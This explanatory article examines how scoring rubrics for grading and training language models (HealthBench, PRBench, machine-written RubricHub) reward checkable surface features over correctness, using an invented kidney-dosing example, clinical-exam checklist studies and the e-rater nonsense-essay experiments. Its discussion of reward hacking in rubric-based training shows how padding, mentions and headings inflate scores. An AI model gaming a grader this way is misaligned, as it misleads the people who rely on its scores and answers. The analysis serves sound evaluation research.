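# Rubrics that reward checkable surface features instead of correctness

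## What is a scoring rubric, and what does it mean to reward a surface feature?

A scoring rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a grader uses to score an answer. Teachers used rubrics long before anyone applied them to language models. The survey *The Rules of the Game* (2026) describes a rubric in education as a scoring guide that sets out which aspects of a piece of work count and what stronger or weaker work looks like on each. A holistic rubric leads to one overall mark, while an analytic rubric breaks the judgement into items that the marker scores separately. Developers of language models mostly use analytic rubrics, which they often call "checklists".

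Some questions can be graded without a rubric. If the question is which material has a certain band gap, a program can compare the answer with the name on file. A medical consultation, a legal memo or a research report has no such reference answer. Two competent lawyers can write memos that are both sound but differ in structure, in the cases they cite and even in the course they recommend. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write long research reports, says that tests built on short factual answers fall short for such work because there is often no single correct answer.

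An expert or a language model could rate the memo from 1 to 10. But experts are expensive, and *The Rules of the Game* warns that a model judging without stated criteria tends to be inconsistent, and that a single number doesn't show where the answer failed. A rubric falls between checking for an exact match and giving an overall impression. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe matching a known answer as a rubric with one criterion, "gives the correct answer", and a weight of 1. Open-ended work needs more criteria because no single one is enough to judge it.

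### Criteria, weights and the flat sum

A criterion is one statement about the answer that a grader can mark as met or not met. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,100 tasks in law and finance, 182 professionals wrote between 10 and 30 criteria for each task. *PRBench*'s rules for a good criterion are typical of the field. A criterion should cover exactly one aspect of the answer, most readers should agree on whether an answer meets it, and it should contain all the information a grader needs.

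The weight sets how much a criterion counts. In PRBench it is any whole number from -10 to 10 except zero, and in ResearchRubrics the scale runs from -5 to 5. Positive weights go to things a good answer has, and negative weights go to faults. The PRBench experts first chose a label, from "critically important" down to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that label's range.

The grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion. A person can do this, but when there are thousands of answers to mark, the grader is usually a language model. The model reads the question, the answer and the criteria, and returns a yes or no for each criterion, often with a line of explanation. Its verdict can depend heavily on the instructions it is given. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes instructions that count a criterion with several parts as met only if the answer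 satisfies all of them, but don't require every example introduced by "such as". So if a criterion calls for practical ways to save electricity "such as" three named ones, an answer that offers one of the three passes. Sharma and colleagues also tried a middle verdict, "partially satisfied", worth half the weight.

The verdicts then go into a formula, which in its commonest form is a flat sum:

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all positive weights)

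Suppose a rubric for a legal memo has four criteria: identifies the right limitation period (8), applies it to the client's dates (6), suggests a next step (2), and relies on an irrelevant statute (-4). The positive weights add up to 16. A memo that identifies the right period, suggests a next step and relies on the irrelevant statute scores (8 + 2 - 4) / 16, or 0.375.

Two properties of this formula matter later. First, it counts each criterion independently, so a memo earns the two points for suggesting a next step whether or not the step makes sense given the rest of the memo. Second, points are interchangeable. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese clinical cases, calls such scoring compensatory because a gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another. Labels do not change this. Akyürek and colleagues reserve weights of 8 to 10 for elements without which an answer would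 fail to address the question, but in the formula such an element only has a larger weight, and enough smaller ones can make up for missing it.

Another way to combine the verdicts is to give a model grader the whole rubric and ask for a single rating. The designer then doesn't have to choose exact weights, but the rating doesn't show how much each criterion contributed. The flat sum is popular partly because anyone can check it.

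### HealthBench

The best-known example is HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries helped build it. The conversations are realistic but partly synthetic. They run over several turns and in several languages, and the person asking may be a layperson or a clinician. The model under test writes the next reply, and a model grader checks it against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation.

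HealthBench uses the flat sum, with points from -10 to 10. An answer with enough negative points would score below zero, so a last step, described in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), clips each result to the range from 0 to 1. (PRBench, which takes its method from HealthBench, clips only the average over all tasks, so negative scores on individual tasks still count toward it.) The benchmark was still in use in November 2026, when the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gave results for HealthBench Hard and HealthBench Professional, two tests from the same family. GPT-5.6-sol, the stronger of the two models listed for comparison, scored about 41 out of 100 on HealthBench Hard after a correction for length.

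Researchers now use rubrics to train models as well as test them. In training, the model writes several answers, a grader scores each one, and the scores serve as rewards that make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) reviews the literature on this practice. Gunjal and colleagues used HealthBench for both purposes, setting aside 1,000 of its conversations for testing and training on about 3,500 of the others. A weakness in a rubric therefore makes a model's score less accurate and can also shape the next model.

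### A dosing question

A small case makes it easier to see what a rubric rewards. It is an invention for illustration and not medical guidance.

A man of 80 weighs 60 kg. A blood test puts his creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, at 2.0 mg/dL. He needs a drug (also invented) that leaves the body through the kidneys. The dose is 100 mg daily if his creatinine clearance, a measure of how fast the kidneys do their work, is above 30 mL/min, and 50 mg daily otherwise. Doctors can estimate clearance with the Cockcroft-Gault formula, which for a man is (140 - age) x weight / (72 x creatinine). Here that comes to

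(140 - 80) x 60 / (72 x 2.0) = 3,600 / 144 = 25 mL/min.

Since 25 is below 30, the right dose is 50 mg. The rubric has eight criteria, with weights that add up to 20:

| No. | The answer ... | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | says that kidney function sets the dose | 2 |
| 2 | names the Cockcroft-Gault formula | 2 |
| 3 | gives the clearance as 25 | 3 |
| 4 | picks the dose band that matches the clearance found | 3 |
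| 5 | recommends 50 mg | 4 |
| 6 | advises a repeat blood test | 2 |
| 7 | mentions drug interactions | 2 |
| 8 | uses headings | 2 |

Each of these items looks reasonable on its own. A doctor might well want a repeat blood test and a word about interactions, and headings do help a reader. The recommended dose rightly carries the largest weight. The balance of weights is also fairly realistic. Gunjal and colleagues print a real rubric from their training data, written by a language model, for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. Stating the recommended dose earns 5 of that rubric's 22 positive points, or 23%, compared with 20% in the invented case. Two more points go to an answer that interprets one of the laboratory values as a sign of severe acidosis, an item marked as optional in the rubric.

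### Presence, absence and surface

An answer meets a presence-based criterion by containing something, such as a fact, recommendation, warning or format. It meets an absence-based criterion by avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented source. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort HealthBench's criteria this way. Presence-based criteria carried 76.1% of the weight, absence-based criteria carried 22.5%, and the rest fit neither class.

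A rubric writer can discourage the same fault with either a negative or a positive weight. Mahmoud and colleagues count both "relies on an irrelevant statute" at -4 and "relies on no irrelevant statute" at +4 as absence-based, but the two forms produce different scores. The second adds 4 to the denominator and gives 4 points to every memo that avoids the fault. The legal memo above has the fault, and its score rises from 0.375 to 10 / 20, or 0.5, under the second form. When Mahmoud and colleagues reworded HealthBench's negative criteria as positive ones, the score for one small model's answers rose from 0.21 to 0.47, so a rubric score is hard to interpret without knowing which form the rubric uses.

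Criteria that reward the absence of errors have a weakness too, because an empty response can satisfy them. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that writes and revises rubrics automatically, therefore flags most prohibitions and prefers criteria that describe what a response should do. Its exceptions include safety criteria that are truly necessary.

Presence and absence concern what a criterion requires of an answer. Whether it rewards a surface feature is a separate matter. A surface feature is a property that a grader can check without judging whether the answer is right: a keyword, a mention, a heading. Take one piece of content from the dosing case and write it as a criterion in two ways:

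- "Mentions kidney function."
- "Correctly concludes that the dose is 50 mg because the clearance is below 30 mL/min."

The first criterion has the form "mentions X", and the second has the form "correctly concludes Y because of X". A grader can check the first by searching the text for the word "kidney". Any answer that contains the word passes, including one that says the man's kidneys are fine and he can have the full dose. To check the second, the grader must find the answer's conclusion, compare it with the right one, and confirm that the answer gives the clearance as the reason.

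Both are presence-based by the wording test that Ryu and colleagues gave their grader. Putting a word like "correctly" before a specific required fact does not make a criterion absence-based, because the answer still passes by containing something. Mahmoud and colleagues draw the line less sharply. They classify "verified correctness", where the grader must check the truth independently, as absence-based, though their sample items are about answers free of false statements. The wording test is easier to apply, and it separates whether a criterion is presence-based from whether it is substantive. Many presence-based criteria are substantive, and some absence-based ones are superficial, since a word search is enough to enforce an instruction not to mention a certain topic. Akyürek and colleagues give the example of a negative criterion for discussing a section of the US tax code that is irrelevant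 to the question. The grader only needs to spot the section number, because the expert who wrote the criterion had already decided that the section was irrelevant.

All eight criteria in the dosing rubric are presence-based. Five of them (1, 2, 6, 7 and 8), worth 10 of the 20 points, reward surface features. *Rubricon* singles out criteria like number 2, which give credit for declaring a method whether or not the answer carries it out correctly. Criteria 3 and 5 are not superficial in the same sense. A program could check them by searching for "25" and "50 mg", but finding those values amounts to finding the right answer, because the rubric writer did the calculation beforehand and put the results into the criteria. Criterion 4 is hard to classify because a grader has to compare the dose with the clearance, which takes more than spotting a word, yet an answer with the wrong clearance can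 pass.

It is harder to say how much of a real rubric rewards surface features. In the HealthBench breakdown, criteria for mentioning a topic, for safety disclaimers and for style together hold about 32% of the weight. Another 32% goes to specific assertions, which are claims the rubric writer has spelled out and the answer must make. The finer categories are rough, though. Mahmoud and colleagues illustrate the category for listing several entities with an item that is really a single claim, that two groups of skin conditions share some features.

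### Two answers

Suppose the dosing question gets two answers. The short one says in three sentences that kidney function sets the dose, the man's clearance is 25 mL/min, and he should therefore take the lower dose, 50 mg daily. It names no formula, has no headings and offers no further advice. It is correct and meets criteria 1, 3, 4 and 5.

The long answer fills a page and has headings. It explains that the dose depends on the kidneys, names the Cockcroft-Gault formula and writes it out. But it uses a creatinine of 1.0, when the blood test result was 2.0. The formula gives 3,600 / 72, or 50 mL/min, which is above 30, so the answer recommends 100 mg daily. It also advises a repeat blood test and discusses interactions with other drugs. It meets criteria 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8, but a patient who followed it would take twice the right dose.

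## Why do rubric criteria drift toward what is easy to check?

Educational testing specialists worked on this problem long before anyone graded a language model. They call the ability or quality that a test should measure its construct. For the dosing question, the construct might be the ability to choose a safe dose for a patient with weak kidneys. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two major threats to the meaning of a score. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out important parts of the construct. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores also differ for reasons unrelated to the construct, such as a readiness to guess. Messick held that both threats are present in every assessment.

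Irrelevant variance can lower or raise a score. A science test in difficult English gives weak readers lower marks than their knowledge of science deserves, which Messick calls irrelevant difficulty. With irrelevant easiness, a clue in a question's format or a passage the candidate already knows makes the mark too high.

Haladyna and Downing, in a 2004 article on high-stakes testing, treat construct-irrelevant variance as a systematic error. So does *Evaluating the validity evidence of an OSCE*, a study of a practical examination at a new medical school, which lists flawed checklists among the causes. The point is easiest to see if one writes a score as a sum:

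observed score = true score + random error + systematic error

Averaging over many questions tends to cancel random errors but not systematic ones. The dosing rubric gives a total of 4 of its 20 points for advising a repeat blood test and using headings. A model that routinely does both gains 0.2 on that question, whatever dose it recommends. If every rubric in a benchmark gave four points in twenty for features the model routinely adds, its average score would still be inflated by 0.2 after 5,000 questions, and adding more questions would make that average more precise without correcting it.

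A single criterion can cause both of Messick's problems. The criterion "names the Cockcroft-Gault formula" does so if its writer wanted to test whether the answer can estimate kidney function. The short answer estimates it correctly but loses two points because it names no formula. The long answer gets the two points for naming the formula, even though it uses the wrong creatinine value. This irrelevant variance lowers one score and raises the other. The criterion also doesn't test whether the right numbers go into the formula, which is the part of the skill that matters most to the patient. Criterion 3 partly makes up for this by requiring the result, 25, but a rubric without such an item would have no way to correct for it.

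Whether a criterion is superficial depends on what the score is meant to measure. Messick calls the question of which sources of variance are irrelevant to a construct "tricky and contentious". Skill at explaining mathematics may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, yet it belongs in a test of broader mathematical ability. Naming the formula matters if a pharmacist has to check the calculation, and the finance half of PRBench has a category that rewards formulas and reasoning steps that let another professional review the work.

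### Criteria that graders dispute

If graders disagree about a criterion, the score depends on who grades. Rubric teams therefore look for disputed criteria and cut or reword them. Akyürek and colleagues had a second expert review and edit each task, and they ran an automatic check to keep the criteria "objective, self-contained, and easy-to-grade".

Suppose a draft of the dosing rubric contains two items, "names the Cockcroft-Gault formula" and "sensibly weighs the danger of too much of the drug against the danger of too little". Competent graders will nearly always agree on the first. On the second, one grader may accept a single sentence while another wants a comparison of specific harms. Graders may also disagree because the criterion tests something difficult, and one spots a flaw in the argument that the other missed. Agreement is low in both cases, so the figure alone doesn't distinguish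 between them. The writer can drop the item or reword it until graders agree, and the quickest rewording is "mentions the risk of overdose".

Requiring agreement on criteria favours surface features, even if nobody involved prefers them, because people can more easily agree that a word is present than that an argument is sound. This is an inference from the procedure, not a measured effect, and careful teams do keep demanding criteria. A PRBench rubric for a question about how a bank can stay above its minimum liquidity ratio during a market shock gives 7 points for putting the bank's sources of secured borrowing in the right order. It gives 10 points for including at least three numerical early-warning triggers, which a grader can count without checking whether they suit the bank.

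### The rules for writing criteria

The instructions given to rubric writers also push criteria toward what is easy to check. PRBench's rules require each criterion to cover one aspect and be "binary (true or false) and objective". In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) print the longer guide they gave the language model GPT-4.1 to write rubrics for training. It also asks for one aspect per criterion and a yes-or-no verdict.

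The guide warns that a rubric is not good if all its items are like "the response mentions A". Yet several of the items it approves only check for a mention, such as that George Washington served two terms or that the capital of Canada is Ottawa. It rejects "the response must be accurate" as vague, then offers as a model a criterion that asks for exactly three examples. In the sample rubric at the end, which is for a song request, one of the two items gives 2 points to a response that explicitly states it is listing French romantic songs. A response could earn those points even if the songs it listed were neither French nor romantic.

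A less obvious problem with limiting each criterion to one aspect is that it can remove the reasoning from the rubric. According to the guide, a writer can split most criteria that contain the word "and". That works well for two separate facts about Washington, but badly when the second half depends on the first. For example, "Concludes that the dose is 50 mg because the clearance is below 30" becomes "says that the clearance is below 30" and "recommends 50 mg". Neither new criterion includes the link between the clearance and the dose, so an answer that reports the clearance correctly but picks 50 mg because the man is 80 passes both.

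Another rule works against the drift. Both sets of instructions require a criterion to contain everything a grader needs, so by the guide's standard "mentions the capital city of Canada" is unacceptable but the version that names Ottawa is fine. The writer therefore has to put the right answer in the criterion, and a response with the wrong city no longer passes.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to refine their rubrics after the first draft. They took the two responses that scored highest under the current rubric, asked a model what distinguished them and added the difference as a new or revised criterion. In one medical case, two strong responses tied until the rubric gained a criterion for mentioning that urgent imaging is required to confirm the diagnosis. A language model then sorted the changes in the health rubrics by type. The most common type, at 16.7%, was requiring explicit statements,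 justifications or declarations. Another 11.7% of changes shifted the focus from superficial to substantive qualities, and 3.3% called for causal explanations.

Refining the rubrics with four pairs of strong responses raised how often they agreed with the judge's preference from 40.3% to 49.2%, measured on pairs of fairly strong responses. (A rubric can fall below 50% because ties counted as wrong.) The judge was again GPT-4.1, so the comparison shows that the rubrics came closer to that model's preferences, but not whether they came closer to an expert's. Still, a criterion that begins with "mentions" can be informative.

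### Errors are harder to list than good content

Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a rubric writer can list the facts, warnings and formatting that a good answer should have, but nobody can list every way an answer might be misleading, bloated, overconfident or subtly false. This would be true even if every grader agreed and every writer were careful.

The dosing case has one correct clearance and many possible wrong ones. A rubric writer who had seen the long answer could penalize its wrong creatinine, but that penalty would miss other errors. The next answer might swap the man's age and weight, which gives (140 - 60) x 80 / 144, or about 44, and again leads to the wrong dose. Another might reach the correct 25 but apply the wrong threshold.

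A catch-all criterion such as "contains no false statements" requires the grader to know the truth about everything in the answer. Graders will also disagree about it more often, so it is likely to break the rules above. Gunjal and colleagues tried a fixed list of four general criteria, one of which asked for correct information without errors. Models trained on it did worse than models trained on rubrics written for each question. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to general criteria missing both what a question requires and how answers to it usually fail.

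Their question-specific rubrics did include items for expected mistakes, called pitfalls, which made up 13.1% of the criteria in medicine and 14.5% in science. The score on a sample of HealthBench was 37.2% whether or not pitfalls were used in training. They suggest that models struggle to write useful pitfalls because doing so requires anticipating the most common or most serious errors. Their own instructions may have contributed. Every pitfall had to begin with either "Recommends" or "Does not mention", and the second form penalizes omissions. The one pitfall in the sodium bicarbonate rubric uses this form. It was meant to catch a mistake, but it takes a point from an answer for not mentioning the risks of correcting the acidosis too fast.

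A rubric writer who worries about discouraging good work has another reason to reward content and leave errors unpunished. No More Marking's *How to write a good rubric (for humans and AI)* describes a history assessment in which pupils wrote about 4,000 essays on the Battle of Hastings. The company had an AI check every factual claim in a sample of them, and essays with more false statements scored higher on average. One of the best put the battle in February instead of October, while one of the worst, which was very short, had no factual errors. No More Marking attributes this to ambitious pupils writing more and so having more chances to make mistakes, and argues that strict penalties would teach them to write short, defensive essays. The experiment doesn't rule out that the markers may have just liked longer essays, and a wrong month in an essay matters much less than a double dose of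 a drug.

### Criteria that copy a reference answer

Models now write many of the rubrics used in training. Gunjal and colleagues gave a model each question with a reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria. They described the reference answer as ideal "but not necessarily exhaustive" and told the model to use it only as guidance. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones, for about 20,000 questions in each field.

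The sodium bicarbonate rubric still follows its reference answer closely. The reference gives a formula, uses it to calculate a deficit of 780 units, explains that doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, and recommends 150. The rubric has one item for each of these four steps. An answer that reached the same dose by another method would miss the formula and calculation items, which are worth 8 of the 22 positive points. The rubric therefore measures the ability to choose a dose but also, to some extent, resemblance to the reference answer.

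When the reference answer contains little to copy, the model can take criteria from the wording of the question instead. One chemistry question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (presumably emulsifiers) could affect solubility. The reference answer is a single sentence that names ethanol, but the model still produced seven criteria, several of them based on the question's wording. Naming the right solvent earns 5 of the 24 positive points, and explaining the effect of "immulcifiers", a misspelling copied from the question, earns 4.

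Reference answers make the rubrics better. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on rubrics written by o3-mini, and the models scored 35.9% on a HealthBench sample when o3-mini had seen reference answers and 32.4% when it had not. Models trained on human-written rubrics scored 34.8%. This is good evidence that the reference answers supply facts o3-mini lacked, but weaker evidence that the rubrics reward the right things, because HealthBench also consists mostly of criteria that check whether something is present and would tend to share the same bias.

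### What the rubrics contain

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the outcome in RubricHub, a large collection of rubrics that models generated from reference responses. As with HealthBench, a language model sorted the criteria, in this case 12,956 criteria for 500 questions. The figures are percentages of the total weight.

| What the criterion asks for | RubricHub | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Mention of a topic | 3.3 | 4.7 |
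| A list of several items | 17.9 | 12.6 |
| A specific claim | 49.4 | 31.6 |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4 | 18.6 |
| Style and communication | 11.3 | 8.6 |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2** | **76.1** |
| No false statements | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Absence of some specified fault | 5.0 | 14.7 |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6** | **22.5** |
| Other | 1.1 | 1.4 |

A model classified the criteria, so small differences between rows mean little, but the gap between presence and absence is far too large to be explained by classification errors. The gap is wider in the machine-written RubricHub data than in the physician-written HealthBench, as one would expect if models copy content from reference answers. But the two sets cover different questions, and part of the difference arises because HealthBench includes negative points, while every weight in the RubricHub data is positive.

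The largest category in the table is specific claims, which the rule about self-contained criteria tends to produce. Criteria that only check whether a topic is mentioned hold less than 5% of the weight in both collections, so the table doesn't support the stronger claim that rubrics are mostly keyword searches. Topic mentions, disclaimers and style, the most superficial categories, add up to 23% of the weight in RubricHub and 32% in HealthBench, so by that count HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are more superficial. The presence-based share does show how little of a score depends on anything being wrong with the answer. In RubricHub, criteria that check for false statements hold less than 4% of the weight.

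### The case for checkable criteria

The pressures behind the drift are reasonable, and the most important is the need for graders to agree. Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several models grade the same answers to 101 tasks. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.589 between the two experts and 0.603 between o4-mini and the experts, so the model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. The experts were far from perfect agreement even though the criteria had passed all the checks for objectivity, so looser criteria would probably lead to even less agreement.

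Checkable criteria also help weaker graders. Gunjal and colleagues took about 3,000 health questions with clinician-approved answers and had a model write a worse version of each answer. Graders of different sizes then scored both versions. Every grader preferred the approved answer more often with a rubric than without one, and the smallest graders improved most. But the test suits checklists, because many of the suggested ways to worsen an answer involved removing something, such as a warning, a dosage or step-by-step instructions. A list of required content makes such omissions easy to catch. Other suggestions were to add outdated or confusing information, which graders using such a list can miss.

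Reviewers also check the rubric itself. For PRBench, independent experts reviewed each criterion, gave a short written reason for each judgment, and accepted 93.9% of the criteria. They could do this because each criterion is a separate statement that someone can dispute.

The cost of grading matters most in training. Gunjal and colleagues generated 16 answers to each question, and their rubrics average 7.5 criteria, so checking each criterion separately takes about 120 verdicts every time a question comes up. No expert panel could supply that many, so criteria that a small, cheap model can check reliably are valuable.

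### When a mention is good evidence

A mention can be fair evidence of understanding if the candidate had to think of it unprompted. The dosing question states that the drug leaves the body through the kidneys and that the dose depends on clearance, so a candidate who writes that kidney function sets the dose has only repeated the question. If the question had given only the man's age, weight, blood test and the name of a real drug, the same sentence would show that the candidate knew how the body removes the drug and saw why it mattered here. The item about urgent imaging in *Chasing the Tail* is closer to this case, because whoever answers has to recognise the danger before they have a reason to mention a scan.

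The other condition is that candidates gain nothing by listing everything. As an invented example, suppose half of all candidates understand a case, and 90% of those who understand it mention imaging, compared with 20% of those who don't. Of the candidates who mention imaging, 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%, understand the case. Now suppose extra content isn't penalized, so candidates who don't understand the case name every test they can think of, and 85% of them mention imaging. The share falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.425), or 51%, so mentioning imaging barely helps identify who understands. The criterion's wording and the graders' agreement about whether an answer meets it are the same in both situations.

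Time limits discourage examinees from giving long lists, whereas a language model can easily add another paragraph. Even so, people adapt to what earns marks. *Formative Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs) as an Assessment Tool*, a review of practical examinations in British medical schools, reports that students tend to concentrate on the marking checklist for common scenarios.

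## What happened when examinations of people relied on checklists?

Practical examinations are a good way to see what checklists measure, because researchers can compare candidates' scores with how much training they have had. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates do a short task at each of a series of stations, often interviewing an actor who plays a patient. The examiner may use a binary checklist, ticking off each thing the candidate does, such as asking about sleep, or may give a global rating, which is a judgement of the whole performance on a scale. Medical schools introduced checklists to make marking more objective and consistent.

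### Experienced doctors with low scores

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 clinical clerks (medical students on placement), 14 family practice residents and 14 family physicians. Examiners scored each participant's two 15-minute interviews with a binary checklist and a global rating. The family physicians got significantly better global ratings than the residents and clerks, but significantly worse checklist scores.

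The checklists put the most experienced group last. Unreliability alone would only have blurred the differences between the groups, so the checklists probably rewarded something that doctors do less of as they gain experience. That would be construct-irrelevant variance.

The usual explanation is that checklists reward thoroughness. A clerk who doesn't yet know what is wrong works through all the standard questions, while a physician recognises a likely diagnosis after a few answers and then asks mainly about what could confirm it or rule it out. Suppose a checklist has 20 questions. The clerk asks 16 of them and scores 80%. The physician asks 10 of them, plus four follow-up questions that aren't on the list, and scores 50%, even if the physician understands the patient better.

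The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the low scores. Participants gave a diagnosis after two minutes and again at the end. Accuracy improved in every group, with no significant differences between groups, so the study didn't show that the physicians reached the right answer sooner. With only 14 people per group, it could easily have missed a modest difference.

In a follow-up study, *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures to capture the characteristics of expertise*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) videotaped groups of the same sizes conducting these interviews and coded every utterance. Questions made up 76% of the clerks' utterances and 67% of the experts'. In an interview with 90 utterances, roughly the minimum for the average pace they report, that is about 68 questions against 60. The experts' other utterances included empathic comments, information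 and summaries, which a checklist that counts questions doesn't credit. But the differences were subtle, and only the pattern of summary statements differed significantly between groups. The physicians may therefore have lost points more because they asked different questions than because they asked fewer. They may also have been out of practice at examinations, while the clerks and residents knew what a checklist rewards.

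The main argument for checklists is that examiners who use them give similar marks, but even that advantage is uncertain. In an eight-station OSCE for 96 students finishing their pre-clinical studies, examiners marked 39 students with detailed checklists and gave the other 57 a single global rating per station. Two examiners independently assessed a subset of 39 students. The global ratings were as reliable as the checklists, both between examiners and between stations, and the two kinds of score correlated about equally well with a multiple-choice test. This suggests that examiners don't always need a list of checkable items to reach similar marks, though it doesn't show that rewarding thoroughness did any harm.

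### The reply from internal medicine

Wood and Pugh, medical education researchers in Ottawa, objected that the case against checklists relied mainly on one study with two psychiatry stations. They analysed three rounds of a nine-station OSCE for first- to fourth-year internal medicine residents. Rating-scale scores rose with training while checklist scores did not at only one of the 27 stations. Both rose equally at 13 stations. Wood and Pugh concluded that checklists were as sensitive to training as rating scales at most stations. The other 13 stations fit neither description and may include some where neither score rose, so the firmest finding is that only one station showed a rise in rating-scale scores alone.

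The two studies covered different ranges of expertise, so they don't necessarily conflict. All of Wood and Pugh's candidates were still in training, whereas the doctors with low checklist scores in the 1999 study had finished training. A checklist could track progress through a residency and still underrate someone with 20 years of practice.

The examinations also differed in purpose. Wood and Pugh used a progress test, in which residents in every year answer the same questions, set at the level of someone who has completed training. A fourth-year resident should know more of that content than a first-year resident, and examiners can count it with a checklist. A psychiatric interview may depend more on how the doctor responds to what the patient says, which is harder to list in advance.

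A University of Ottawa thesis, *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies*, provides more evidence that the case matters. It used data on 1,587 candidates in a licensing OSCE. In a depression case and a delirium case, one physician filled in a checklist and another used a rating scale written for that case. Measures of the candidates' expertise explained 16.4% of the variation in pass-fail decisions from the rating scales in both cases, but only 12.7% in one case and 5.7% in the other for decisions from the checklists. The argument for rating scales was strongest for depression, which is also a psychiatric case. However, the rating scales correlated most strongly with a separate rating of how the candidate interacted with the patient, so the physicians may partly have been rewarding a good manner, which can be as superficial as a list of questions.

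The choice and scoring of items also matter. Checklists for physical examinations have given more generalizable scores when they included only items that help separate competing diagnoses than when they listed everything a thorough student might do. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 physicians doing heart ultrasound scans, found that a checklist did distinguish levels of expertise, possibly because it scored each item on a five-point scale, while most earlier studies used binary items.

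Checklists seem to work while candidates improve by doing more of what is listed, and to mislead when skill lies partly in knowing what to leave out. Changes to Canada's specialist examinations fit this pattern. According to *Competence by Design* (2024), the practical and oral parts have moved from checklists toward global ratings to reward thoughtful answers over complete ones. The paper adds that completeness may be more appropriate for junior learners.

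### Essays written to fool a machine

The clerks in these studies may have gained points unintentionally by being thorough. Researchers have tested what happens when writers deliberately try to gain points on machine-scored essays.

ETS, which runs the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, has scored essays with a program called e-rater since 1999. Attali and Burstein (2006) explain in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater V.2* that such programs measure things that tend to accompany good writing, without understanding the essay. Ellis Page, who developed the method in the 1960s, called the quality of interest a "trin" and its measurable stand-in a "prox". For example, a program can count how many of an essay's words aren't on a list of common ones, as a stand-in for judging whether the words are apt.

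The 2006 version of e-rater measured, among other things, the rate of grammatical errors, the level of vocabulary, whether the essay had parts such as a thesis and a conclusion, and the average length of those parts. It combined these measures into a weighted sum, much as a flat sum combines criteria.

Programs that score ordinary essays by surface features agree well with human markers. But Attali and Burstein point out that a program that scored essays only by length would agree with human markers almost as well as the markers agree with each other, and that such a program would clearly not be valid. Agreement can be high because people who write well under time pressure also tend to write more.

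In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues asked writing experts to write GRE essays that e-rater would score too high or too low. The experts first read a description of how e-rater worked and which cue words it looked for. Two trained readers, who didn't know what each writer intended, scored the same essays.

Powers and colleagues summarise the results in a chapter of *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (2014), a collection of ETS studies. Twenty-seven people wrote 63 essays. Of the 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 did, 20 of them by at least one point on the six-point scale. Only 10 of the 24 essays meant to score too low did, which suggests it was easier to add what e-rater measured than to write well without it. The most effective trick was to repeat the same paragraphs, with or without small changes. Essays that rambled, missed the point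 or used faulty logic also got inflated scores if they had relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

E-rater came within one point of a human reader on about 65% of these trick essays, compared with 93% in another study of ordinary essays from about 1,700 prospective graduate students. Agreement between human readers differed much less, at 92% on the trick essays and 99% on the ordinary ones. A scorer that performs almost as well as a person on ordinary essays can therefore do much worse once writers know what it measures.

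*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes a more extreme test. In 2014, Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at MIT, and three undergraduates built a program that takes up to three keywords and generates an essay of fluent nonsense full of long, rare words. He submitted 38 of these essays to ETS's practice site for the GRE. All of them scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 scored 6. One essay with the top score includes the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the site's limit of 1,000. Perelman reached that length by mixing paragraphs from two essays on the same keywords.

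Education Week (2014) quotes him on an earlier result, in which another nonsense essay scored 5.4 out of 6. He argued that if a machine gives a high score to something anyone would call incoherent, it isn't grading human communication. The experiment supports that conclusion about e-rater, but it doesn't show how much a real candidate could gain, since nobody would write such an essay in an examination.

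ETS's own researchers confirmed the weakness on a much larger scale. For *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) used Perelman's program to generate 106,239 essays on 100 topics. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. The researchers explain that the essays had correct spelling, varied sentences, transition words and sophisticated vocabulary, and that adding up enough features of that kind tends to produce a high score. On one vocabulary measure, the nonsense essays' values didn't overlap with those of real essays at all. A human reader would have found that suspicious, but e-rater's formula used only the size of each value, not how unusual it was. A newer version with a measure of coherence gave somewhat lower scores, though still much higher than the essays deserved.

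### What ETS changed

ETS mostly kept the measures and added safeguards. In their 2014 summary, Powers and colleagues report that later versions flag repetitive essays and send them straight to human raters. Other filters check for essays that share few words with the question.

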